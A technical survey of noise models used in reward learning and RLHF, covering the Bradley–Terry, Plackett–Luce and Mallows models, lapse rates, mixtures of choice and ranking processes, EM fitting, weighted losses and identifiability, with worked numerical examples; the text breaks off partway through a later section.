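# Noise models for annotators who mix rational choice with ranking, and their effect on reward learning

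## Choices, rankings and the noise models that link them to a reward

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's answers to infer the reward of each option, a hidden number for how good it is. Economists call this number utility. An annotator, the person judging the options, picks the better of two chatbot replies or ranks four of them, and a program finds the rewards that would make many such answers likely. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage in which developers tune a language model towards replies that people prefer.

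Inferring rewards from people's answers requires a noise model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer for any set of rewards. Under the usual rule, people pick the better option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. But some answers may depend only on how a person ranks the options, not on how far apart their rewards are. One annotator may well give both kinds of answer, and no single standard model combines them. The components for such a model exist, and most come from work in psychology, statistics and econometrics that predates chatbots by decades.

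### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), starts from triples: a prompt, the reply that the annotator preferred and the reply that lost. In their running example the prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the annotator prefers the longer answer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. This network is the reward model. Training adjusts it to maximise the average, over all triples, of

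log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the reply, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features.

If annotators never erred or disagreed, each answer would show only the sign of the reward gap, the difference in reward between two options, and not its size. Under that assumption, no set of rewards could fit data containing a contradiction. A noise model allows for contradictions and uses their frequency to estimate the size of the gap, since a reply that beats a rival 95 times in 100 must have a larger lead than one that wins 60 times. The accuracy of the learned gaps therefore depends on the model's assumption about how the frequency of contradictions varies with the gap.

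*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could train large neural networks. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the fitted probability of preferring a clip depended exponentially on the reward summed over it. Developers of language models adopted the method, and Liu and colleagues (2026) present the same loss as standard, with replies in place of clips.

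### From noisy values to the Boltzmann rule

The logistic function can be derived from a random utility model of choice. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces this kind of model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927). In the model, a person assigns each option A a noisy value U(A) = r(A) + e(A), where r(A) is the reward and e(A) is noise, and picks the option with the highest noisy value. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. Reward learning mostly uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose cumulative probability is exp(−exp(−βx)). Its variance is π²/(6β²), so a large β means little noise.

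Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets from there to a choice rule in a few steps. A person picks A from a set S when U(A) exceeds the noisy value of the best rival. The largest of several independent Gumbel values with the same β is itself a Gumbel value with that β, and its peak lies at

V = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β r(X)), with the sum over all rivals X.

A contest among many options has thus become a contest between two. The difference between two independent Gumbel values with equal β follows a logistic distribution, so A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − V))). Since exp(βV) is just the sum over the rivals, this simplifies to

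P(A from S) = exp(β r(A)) / Σ exp(β r(X)), with the sum over every X in S, A included.

Machine-learning researchers call this the Boltzmann rule, psychologists the Luce rule and econometricians the multinomial logit. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. The axiom fails when options are near-copies. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who is equally likely to name "dog" or "cat" as a favourite pet. Under the rule, adding "feline" to the list makes that person less likely to name "dog".

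McFadden also gives a converse, that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution produces Luce's rule. (McFadden writes "Weibull", but the formula is now called Gumbel.) Fitting the Boltzmann rule as a random utility model with such noise therefore assumes Gumbel errors. Normal noise gives a similar curve, the probit. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the logistic version's popularity to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics. Other departures from perfect choice need a different model. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, include one with a limit of discernibility, for people who cannot tell apart two options with similar rewards.

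The same noise distribution can represent either inconsistency within one person, who might answer differently tomorrow, or differences between people who each have fixed tastes and answer consistently. McFadden points out that the two accounts are formally equivalent when an experimenter draws people at random and asks each for one choice. Sun and colleagues adopt a version of the second account, in which every annotator answers deterministically but has a personal bias about each reply.

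The multiplier β is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, every option is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the rule as covering the range between random and optimal choice, but doubt that people fall anywhere in that range, because human errors are often systematic and not just frequent.

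### Pairs and ordered lists

With two options the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( β (r(A) − r(B)) ).

With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to ordered lists. The annotator picks the best option by the Boltzmann rule, sets it aside, picks the best of the remainder by the same rule, and continues until one option is left. For three options,

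P(A, then B, then C) = [exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)) + exp(β r(C)))] × [exp(β r(B)) / (exp(β r(B)) + exp(β r(C)))].

Econometricians call this model the rank-ordered logit or, as Koyejo notes in the course slides *Human Preference Models*, the exploded logit, because it explodes each ranking into a series of choices. A ranking of four replies becomes a choice from four, then from three, then from two.

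An annotator can also produce Plackett–Luce rankings by sorting all the options at once instead of choosing repeatedly. John Yellott proved in 1977 that a person who draws one noisy Gumbel value for each option and sorts the options by those values follows the Plackett–Luce model; *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) restates the result. The noise must again be Gumbel. *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) gives Yellott's theorem as an "if and only if", meaning that independent noise on the scores yields Plackett–Luce rankings only when it is Gumbel noise of identical scale. Since sorting once and making a series of fresh choices give the same probabilities, no number of rankings could distinguish them. It also makes no difference whether an annotator ranks only the replies on the screen or has a longer ranking in mind and reads off the relevant part.

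For any two options in the list, the chance that A ranks above B is again the Bradley–Terry probability, with the same rewards and the same β, so these rankings carry information about the gaps between rewards. Alipour and Goyal (2026) show how much this information can help in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, which studies large elections where voters' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the Borda rule, which scores a candidate by the number of rivals below it on each ballot, the best candidate's average reward is at most β(1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)) times the winner's. This limit is about 2.2 at β = 1 and 5.1 at β = 5, however many candidates stand. No such limit exists if voters rank without error, because without noise the votes don't reflect the strength of their preferences.

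### Errors that do not shrink as the gap grows

In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of an upset falls towards zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their contractors. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, on the ground that human raters have some constant probability of error even when one clip is far better. Such a constant is a lapse rate. With lapse rate ε, the probability becomes

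P(A beats B) = (1 − ε) σ( β (r(A) − r(B)) ) + ε/2.

If 10% of answers are random (ε = 0.1), the better option can win at most 95% of the time, because half of the random answers favour it. The 10% was an assumption of the model, not a measurement. The other answers still depend on the gap in reward between the options, so the lapse rate only compresses the choice curve to between 5% and 95%.

The Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957, drops the response to the gap altogether. It has no reward in it. It has a reference order and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1, and each list has the probability

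P(list) = φ^d / Z,

where d is the number of pairs that the list reverses relative to the reference order and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference order is A, B, C, the list C, B, A reverses three pairs and has φ³ times the probability of the reference order. With φ near zero almost everyone returns the reference order, and with φ = 1 all lists are equally likely. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) stresses that this is not a random utility model. The noise acts on pairs: a person gets each pair right with a fixed probability, and the model keeps only those sets of answers that form a consistent list.

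The chance that a random list puts A above B has a closed form, which *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) gives. If A stands k places above B in the reference order, it is

(k + 1) / (1 − φ^(k+1)) − k / (1 − φ^k).

For neighbours, k = 1, this comes to 1/(1 + φ). Only the number of places matters. A made-up case shows the contrast. Let A stand directly above B in the reference order, set β = 1, and set φ at 0.37 so that the Mallows and Bradley–Terry models agree at a gap of 1:

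| Reward gap between A and B | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with 10% lapse rate | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 61% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 73% |

The models can be hard to tell apart unless the data include options whose gaps in reward vary. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett–Luce model produces the ranking A, B, C 48.6% of the time, and so does the Mallows model with the same φ. If A's reward rises to 5, the Plackett–Luce figure increases to 71.3%, while the Mallows figure stays at 48.6%.

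*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies Mallows noise to the training of language models. It gives each prompt its own φ, so that people can agree more on some prompts, such as the sum of one and one, than on others, such as the best city to live in. Its noise model starts from an option's place in the reference order instead of its reward. Finding that order is computationally hard, so the training loss replaces it with a continuous score from the language model itself. One of the paper's two losses then differs from the usual Bradley–Terry-type loss only by a multiplier for each prompt, which shows that a rank-based model can end up close to a reward-based one in practice.

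*Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) combines lapses with Mallows noise. It draws each user's latent ranking from a Mallows model, then lets the user's answers about pairs contradict that ranking at a fixed error rate. The same person can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can express.

### Ranking as a question and ranking as a process

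"Ranking" can mean either a question format or a process for answering. A ranking format asks for an ordered list. In a ranking process, such as the Mallows model, answers depend on the order of the options by reward but not on the size of the reward gaps between them. In a choice process, a larger gap makes the better option more likely to be chosen.

The format of the question does not determine which process an annotator uses. An annotator who fills in a ranking form by making repeated Boltzmann choices is using a choice process, and the resulting list holds information about the gaps in reward between replies. Another annotator, asked to choose between two replies, may use a ranking process, looking up their places in a settled mental order and making mistakes at a constant rate.

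Under the Plackett–Luce model, rewards estimated from lists should match rewards estimated from pairs, apart from sampling error, because every factor of the formula uses the same rewards and the same β. If they do not match, the way people answer or the noise in their answers differs between the two formats. People may take less care over the bottom of a list, which would lower β there. They may fill the list from the worst option upwards, which the formula does not describe. Or they may sort the options without weighing how much better one is than another. Survey experiments that ask people both kinds of question can test for a mismatch, but a mismatch alone does not identify its cause.

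The division between deliberate choice and ranking-style judgement is a way to model patterns in annotators' answers, not evidence of two separate mental mechanisms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go, and they divide the process differently. In their account, people first evaluate the options on several criteria, then weigh the criteria against each other where they can, then decide. The evaluation may produce either values or a ranking. An analyst can still use a mixing weight to model an annotator as partly choosing and partly ranking, as long as the analyst does not treat the weight as a fact about the annotator's mind.

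### Identifiability and accuracy

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Rewards are nearly always identifiable only "up to" some transformation, meaning a change to the rewards that leaves every answer probability the same. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry model determines rewards at best up to an additive constant. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to mean zero and constant spread partly for this reason. The scale of the rewards is also undetermined, because doubling the coefficient β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. Bierlaire notes that analysts therefore usually set β to 1 and estimate the rest. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* warns that a parameter the data cannot identify may still exist. For example, two groups of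 annotators can differ in how noisy they are even though each group's answers, taken alone, fit β = 1.

If β may be negative, even the sign of the reward is undetermined, because a person with the opposite rewards who is always more likely to choose the worse option would give identical answers. Under the Mallows model, unlimited data determine the reference order and φ, but every reward consistent with that order fits equally well.

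Even a perfect fit does not guarantee that the learned reward is the annotator's true reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who attend to only some of the differences between two replies and otherwise fall back on a default, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. A consistent default fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learned reward includes it. Without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of reward, attention and default would explain the same data.

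Accuracy also has two meanings. A learned reward can get the order right, always giving the better option the higher number. It can also get the gaps between options right, up to a common multiplier. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough for language models, because a reward model's purpose is to pick out the good reply. They call this property order consistency, show that an ordinary binary classifier can be trained toward it, as the Bradley–Terry model can, and support the classifier with more than 12,000 experimental runs.

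This argument seems right for picking the best of several finished replies, but it does not carry over to every use of a reward. The RLHF objective that Liu and colleagues set out maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and an average depends on the gaps between rewards. With the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, a policy that produces A half the time and C half the time averages 1, the same as one that always produces B. If the rewards are 5, 1 and 0, the order is unchanged, but the first policy averages 2.5 and the second still averages 1.

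*ResponseRank* (2025) uses signals of how strong each preference is to rank comparisons within groups, so that stronger preferences receive larger reward gaps. A comparison with no strength signal forms its own group, where the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

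## Theory: three meanings of the mixing weight

When an analyst learns a reward from both choices and rankings, the mixing weight determines how much each contributes. The term can refer to three quantities: the share of the data that consists of choices (s), the probability that an annotator used the choice process for a given answer (w), or a multiplier that a developer puts on the choice part of a training loss (λ). All three range from 0 to 1, so a weight of 0.6 may mean different things in two papers.

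Researchers have published versions of all three constructions. The worked examples with options A, B and C combine a Boltzmann choice process with a Mallows ranking process, and both use the same reward. No standard model does this, so the numbers in these examples are illustrative and don't come from the literature.

### Pooled likelihood: the weight as a share of the data

In the simplest case the analyst knows which answers are choices and which are rankings, and believes that one reward lies behind both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for such data. It treats any piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes, more or less well, to obtain a high reward. The analyst has to specify two things. The choice set C contains the options that the person could have picked. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory,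 a sequence of the robot's states and actions, because the reward is a function of trajectories and not of button presses or sentences. The likelihood is then the Boltzmann rule:

P(c | r, C) = exp( β r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β r(ψ(c′)) ), with the sum over every c′ in C.

If an option could stand for several trajectories, ψ gives a probability distribution over them, and their expected reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

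For a comparison of two video clips, C contains the two clips, ψ leaves them unchanged, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. For an emergency stop, C contains two options, switching the robot off and doing nothing. The function ψ maps "off" to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" to the path that the robot would have completed, so pressing the button is also treated as a comparison of two trajectories. If stopping has a reward of 0 and carrying on has a reward of −2, a person with β = 1 presses the button 88% of the time. For the instruction "Avoid the rug", C is the set of instructions that the person might have given, and ψ maps this instruction to a uniform distribution over all the paths that miss the rug.

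For a demonstration, C is the set of all trajectories the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes such implicit sets, so the analyst may get them wrong and infer a worse reward. Later papers still use the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six types of feedback with it, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to choose which feedback to give a learner.

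Ranked lists fit the framework only in part. A Plackett–Luce list is a series of reward-rational choices from a shrinking set rather than a single choice, which is one reason why Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replace single choices with partial orderings in their LEOPARD method. A Mallows list does not fit. Its probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs reversed from the reference order. This equals exp(−d · ln(1/φ)), which has the form of a Boltzmann choice among lists where each list scores −d. But under Jeon and colleagues' definition the score must be an expected reward, which changes smoothly as the rewards change. d jumps when two options trade places in the reference order and is otherwise constant, so no fixed grounding function can produce this score as an expected reward.

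An analyst can still pool the two kinds of data, because pooling requires only that each answer have some likelihood. Jeon and colleagues assume that answers are independent once the reward is fixed, multiply their probabilities and give each answer its own β. With N_C choices and N_R rankings the same idea gives

L(r) = Π P_C(y_i | r, β_C) × Π P_R(y_j | r, β_R),

where the first product covers the choices and the second the rankings. If the rankings follow the Mallows model, φ replaces β_R and only the order of the rewards enters the second product. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of answers gives

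s · (average log P_C) + (1 − s) · (average log P_R), with s = N_C / (N_C + N_R).

So the pooled likelihood does contain a mixing weight, but nobody sets it. With 800 comparisons and 200 lists, s is 0.8.

This share is a poor guide to influence. A Plackett–Luce list of four replies contains three choices, so counting choices instead of answers puts the comparisons' share at 800 out of 1,400, or 57%. Influence also depends on noise. For two options with nearly equal rewards, one comparison carries Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number, of β²/4 about the gap. An answer with β = 0.5 therefore carries a quarter as much information as one with β = 1. The data cannot determine the two coefficients and the reward's scale together, but under a shared reward they can determine the ratio between the coefficients. *Relatively Rational* estimates such ratios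 between annotators from their choices alone. Econometricians estimate similar ratios when they combine surveys with purchase records.

The pooled formula also takes the share as given, as if the people running the study had decided how many answers of each type to collect. If annotators decide, the share is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who could have corrected a robot or told it what to do, but switched it off. That decision, which they call a meta-choice, suggests that the off switch was the better intervention. They model it with another Boltzmann rule that has its own β. Something similar could happen when annotators may either rank all four chatbot replies or name only the best. They might name only the best because the other three seem equally bad, and a likelihood that ignores the decision would leave out that information.

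In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) pool comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, with a separate noise model for each. In the ratings model, a trajectory has a noisy value, and the annotator's score depends on which cutpoints that value falls between. In the model for stops, the chance of an intervention grows with the reward the robot has already forgone. Neither is a Boltzmann choice, which shows that pooling extends beyond reward-rational choice. Baur, Metz and colleagues argue for a joint likelihood on the grounds that the data and the noise models then determine the influence of each feedback type, with no weights to tune by hand.

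The objective that Baur and colleagues give does not fully support this. It averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type and then adds the averages. Their grid-world experiments use 64 comparisons and one demonstration, so the single demonstration gets the same total weight as all 64 comparisons together. A joint likelihood would instead add the log-likelihoods of all the answers without averaging. Averaging by type amounts to choosing equal weights for the types, which may be sensible.

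### Latent mixture: the weight as a probability

The pooled likelihood needs a label on every answer. The question format supplies one, but the format does not reveal the process. If the process is hidden, the analyst can treat it as random. With probability w the answer comes from the choice process, and otherwise from the ranking process:

P(y) = w · P_C(y | r, β) + (1 − w) · P_R(y | order of r, φ).

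Both processes share the reward r. The lapse model that Christiano and colleagues assumed is a simple case, with w fixed at 0.9 and random answering in place of the ranking process.

Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that an annotator returns the list B, A, C. The choice process is the Plackett–Luce model with β = 1. It picks B first with probability 0.245 and then A over C with probability 0.881, so it produces the list with probability 0.216. The ranking process is the Mallows model with φ = 1/9, which puts adjacent items in the right order 90% of the time. The list reverses one pair, so its probability under this model is φ/Z = 0.111/1.248 = 0.089. With a weight of w = 0.6 on the choice process, the mixture gives 0.6 × 0.216 + 0.4 × 0.089 = 0.165. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the list came from the choice process is the first term divided by the total, or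 0.78.

The same calculation for all six possible lists gives:

| List | Plackett–Luce | Mallows | Mixture, w = 0.6 | Probability that the choice process produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.801 | 0.612 | 0.48 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.75 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.78 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.82 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.91 |
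| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.97 |

The Mallows model gives A, C, B and B, A, C the same probability because each reverses one pair, while the Plackett–Luce model makes B, A, C a little more likely. In this example, a list in the expected order is slight evidence for the ranking process and any error is evidence for the choice process, but only because φ = 1/9 makes the ranking process more accurate. With φ = 0.37, for which both processes return A, B, C equally often, the figure for B, A, C drops from 0.78 to 0.64, so what we infer from a single answer depends at least as much on the assumed noise as on the answer.

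In practice the analyst knows none of these parameters. The usual tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm for data with a missing label, which here is the process behind each answer. *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* (2014) sets out the steps for mixtures of several Mallows models and for mixtures of several Plackett–Luce models. A mixture of one of each, with a shared reward, needs the following steps:

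1. Set β to 1 to fix the scale, and guess starting values for w, φ and the rewards.
2. Expectation step: for each answer y_i, compute the probability that it came from the choice process, g_i = w P_C(y_i) / [ w P_C(y_i) + (1 − w) P_R(y_i) ].
3. Maximisation step: set w to the average of the g_i. Then find the rewards and the φ that maximise Σ [ g_i log P_C(y_i) + (1 − g_i) log P_R(y_i) ].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

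Suppose there are ten lists: six are A, B, C; two are B, A, C; one is A, C, B; and one is C, A, B. The rewards and φ are fixed at the values in the table, and w starts at 0.5. The expectation step gives a g of 0.38 for each A, B, C list, 0.71 for each B, A, C list, 0.67 for the A, C, B list and 0.87 for the C, A, B list. The average over the ten lists is 0.52, which becomes the new w. With further rounds, w converges to 0.68. EM will return a number like this whether or not the data can determine w.

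The rewards are the hardest parameters to update. The Plackett–Luce term changes smoothly with the rewards, and *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* fits it by repeatedly maximising a simpler lower bound. The Mallows term changes only when the order of the rewards does, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, and a gradient-based optimiser can't use it to improve the rewards. With three options, the analyst can find the best rewards compatible with each of the six orders and keep the best set overall. Ten options have 3.6 million orders, so the analyst needs a search heuristic or a smooth substitute for the Mallows term, such as the one Chen and colleagues use in *MallowsPO*. To update φ, the analyst chooses the value at which the expected number of reversals equals the average number in the data, with each list weighted by 1 − g_i.

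EM can also converge to a local maximum, where small changes to the parameters worsen the fit but a distant set of values would fit better. The standard precaution is to run it from many starting points.

#### One draw per answer or one per person

The formula above draws a process afresh for every answer. The best published example of mixing different processes draws once for each person. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, assign each survey respondent to a hidden class, and each class has its own decision rule. In the notation used so far, the likelihood for one person's answers becomes

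w · Π P_C(y_t) + (1 − w) · Π P_R(y_t),

with each product running over that person's answers. The difference affects the inference. If one annotator returns B, A, C for two separate sets of options with the same rewards, the per-answer mixture leaves the choice probability at 0.78 for each list, while the per-person mixture raises it to 0.90 for both, because the answers now count as evidence about the same draw. A per-person model suits annotators with stable habits. It can't describe someone who weighs the options carefully in the morning and falls back on a fixed order by evening.

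One of Hess and colleagues' four case studies concerns 1,676 Danish drivers, who each chose eight times between two car trips that differed only in time and cost. Some drivers always took the cheaper trip (13.7%) and some always took the faster one (6.0%). These lexicographic answers depend only on which trip is better on one attribute, not by how much, so they resemble a ranking process without errors. The researchers fitted a model with one class for drivers who trade time against cost by the Boltzmann rule and one class for each lexicographic rule. The model assigned 13.3% of drivers to the always-cheaper class and 5.8% to the always-faster class, almost exactly the raw shares.

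The researchers then let the value of time vary between drivers within the trading class. The lexicographic shares fell to 6.9% and 2.6%, since the model could now describe about half of these drivers as people who trade but care a great deal about money or time. The two extra classes still improved the fit, by 10 units of log-likelihood, compared with 896 units before tastes could vary. They had a much larger effect on the estimated tastes, reducing the standard deviation of the value of time from 268 to 126 kroner an hour. A small group following another rule had made drivers' tastes look more diverse than they were. The halved shares also show that an estimated w depends on how flexible the choice model is, so it can't be taken as the fraction of people who really use a rule.

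#### Different processes or different rewards

Most mixture models for rankings describe people who want different things. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the top shelf has held cooked meals and the bottom shelf is for toys, so users disagree about the best place. Their model gives a list the probability

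P(list) = Σ α_m · PL(list | R_m),

where PL is the Plackett–Luce probability, R_m is the reward of the m-th kind of person, and α_m is the share of answers from that kind of person. The formula looks like the latent mixture with w, but the roles are reversed. In Myers and colleagues' model the noise process is the same for everyone and the reward differs. In the mixture of choice and ranking processes, the reward is the same and the process differs. The "people" need not be separate individuals, either: Myers and colleagues mention a normally timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry.

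The distinction affects how a developer should use the result. If two groups have different rewards, one reward fitted to both may suit neither, and the developer must decide how to trade off their interests. If they share a reward and differ only in how they answer, a single reward is the right target, and the developer needs to model the noise properly. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, warn about the first case, where a method assumes one kind of annotator but the population has diverse views.

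Lists alone may not show which case applies. The mixture in the table would produce the same data as a crowd who never make mistakes, in which 61% truly prefer the order A, B, C, 16% prefer B, A, C, and so on down the column. Asking the same people the same questions repeatedly would help, because members of that crowd would never change their answers. Hess and colleagues similarly conclude from their case studies that differences in taste found with standard models may actually be differences in decision rule.

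Myers and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the different rewards, even when every component is a Plackett–Luce model. They rely on a theorem that lists of K options are enough, outside exceptional cases, to identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! components. Lists of six are therefore enough for two kinds of people, and lists of eight for six kinds. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns that without identifiability, the voting blocs an EM-type algorithm reports could differ dramatically from the real ones. The theorem does not cover a mixture of a Plackett–Luce and a Mallows component with a shared reward.

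### Weighted loss: the weight as a setting

Developers often skip the probability model and add two losses together:

Loss(r) = λ · L_C(r) + (1 − λ) · L_R(r),

where L_C is the average of −log P_C over the choices and L_R is the average of −log P_R over the rankings. Baur and colleagues describe a robotics method of this kind, which combines demonstrations, corrections and preferences and whose designers fix the balance through settings such as sampling rates. If λ equals s, the loss is the pooled likelihood again. Any other value counts some answers more than others. With 800 comparisons, 200 lists and λ = 0.5, each list counts four times as much as each comparison.

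Unlike w, the multiplier λ is not a probability. For the list B, A, C with λ = 0.6, converting the weighted loss back into a probability gives a product of powers, 0.216^0.6 × 0.089^0.4 = 0.151, whereas the mixture gave a weighted sum, 0.165. The corresponding products for all six lists add up to 0.94, so they do not form a probability distribution. The two methods differ most when one process rules out a list. If the ranking process never errs, it gives B, A, C a probability of zero. The mixture still gives the list a probability of 0.129 and attributes it to the choice process, but the weighted loss becomes infinite.

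Training also cannot find λ the way EM finds w. For any fixed reward, the loss is linear in λ, so minimising over λ pushes it to 0 or 1 and keeps only the smaller of the two losses. A developer must set λ by hand or tune it on held-out answers. But the held-out score also needs a weighting of choices against rankings, so a developer who scores on comparisons alone will get the λ that best predicts comparisons.

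EM uses a weighted loss in its maximisation step, but the weight there is g_i, which the algorithm recomputes in every round. This weight differs between answers. In the example, it is 0.48 for A, B, C and 0.78 for B, A, C.

#### When both noise models are right

Suppose that the choices really do follow P_C and the rankings really do follow P_R, with one true reward r* behind both. The expected choice loss at any reward r exceeds its value at r* by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions that is never negative. The same holds for the ranking loss. The expected excess of the combined loss is therefore

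λ · KL_C(r) + (1 − λ) · KL_R(r),

which is zero at r* and cannot be lower anywhere else. The value of λ has dropped out of the answer. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives this argument for any number of parts and any positive weights, provided that the weights do not depend on the unknown parameter.

For r* to be the only minimum, up to an additive constant, the two kinds of data must together determine it, so λ has to lie strictly between 0 and 1. With Mallows rankings, KL_R is zero for every reward that has the right order, so the choices alone determine the gaps between rewards. Unlimited comparisons of suitable pairs recover these gaps for any positive λ, however small, but not at λ = 0. The argument also requires each noise model to be correct for the answers it scores. A developer who applies a Plackett–Luce loss and a Mallows loss to the same lists has at least one wrong model,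 except in special cases where the two coincide.

With a finite amount of data, λ still affects accuracy. Statisticians call a weighted product of likelihoods a composite likelihood, and Varin, Reid and Firth, in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, describe the choice of weights as a question of efficiency, meaning how small a sampling error the method achieves with a given amount of data. For example, suppose a developer has 800 comparisons and 200 two-item lists, all with β = 1 and all about the same two nearly equal options. A two-item list follows the Bradley–Terry model, so every answer is equally informative. At λ = 0.8, the pooled value, the estimated gap has a variance of 0.0040. At λ = 0.5 the estimate still converges on the true gap, but its variance is 0.0063, as if the developer had discarded 360 of the 1,000 answers.

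Equal weights per answer are best here because the answers are independent. When a developer splits a list of four into its six pairs, the pairs are dependent because they all come from the same few noisy judgements. Varin and colleagues review a related problem, in which an analyst breaks groups of correlated observations into pairs. For a group of n observations, a weight of 1/(n − 1) per pair suits independent data and 1/(n(n − 1)) suits very strong dependence. With n = 4, these weights are 0.33 and 0.08. The best choice also depends on which parameter the analyst wants to estimate. These results are for normal and yes/no data, so the exact weights may not apply to rankings, but the reason for giving less weight to each pair from a longer list still applies.

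#### When a noise model is wrong

If either noise model is wrong, the two divergences no longer reach zero at the same reward. Varin and colleagues give the general result that, under regularity conditions, the estimate converges to the parameter value that minimises the weighted sum of the divergences. Because λ sets the weights, the reward that the estimate converges to now depends on λ.

Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and ranks above B in 88% of two-item lists. The first figure fits a gap of 1 and the second a gap of 2, perhaps because people take more care over lists and β is twice as high there. A developer who assumes β = 1 in both formats will learn the gap at which σ(gap) = 0.73λ + 0.88(1 − λ), which is 1.08 at λ = 0.9, 1.42 at λ = 0.5 and 1.86 at λ = 0.1. Using a separate β for each format would fix this particular mistake, and λ would then no longer matter in the limit.

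Other errors can change the order. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons but ranks above B in only 45% of lists, perhaps because people fill in the form partly out of habit. The learned reward puts A first if λ is above one third and B first if it is below, and collecting more answers in the same proportions will not change that threshold.

Search engine developers face a similar conflict when they train one score both to sort results and to predict a meaningful number for each. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* that the ranking and regression objectives are not necessarily compatible, so a weighted sum gives a less than ideal trade-off for both. With annotator data, a developer who sees only the combined loss also cannot tell whether changing λ affects only sampling error or shifts the fit from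 one reward towards another. An easy check is to fit the reward at several values of λ. If the fitted rewards differ by more than sampling error, at least one of the noise models is wrong or the two kinds of answer do not share a reward.

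## Theory: what the answers can reveal about the reward

If an annotator answered the same comparison often enough, sampling error would vanish and the analyst would know the exact probability P that A beats B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability gives the reward gap directly:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln( P / (1 − P) ).

The logarithm is the log-odds of A winning. With β set to 1, a win rate of 73% means a reward gap of 1, and a win rate of 88% means a gap of 2. If the comparisons link all the options, directly or through other options, they therefore determine every reward up to an additive constant and, if β is unknown, a scale factor. The ratio between two gaps does not depend on β, so the second gap in this example is always twice the first.

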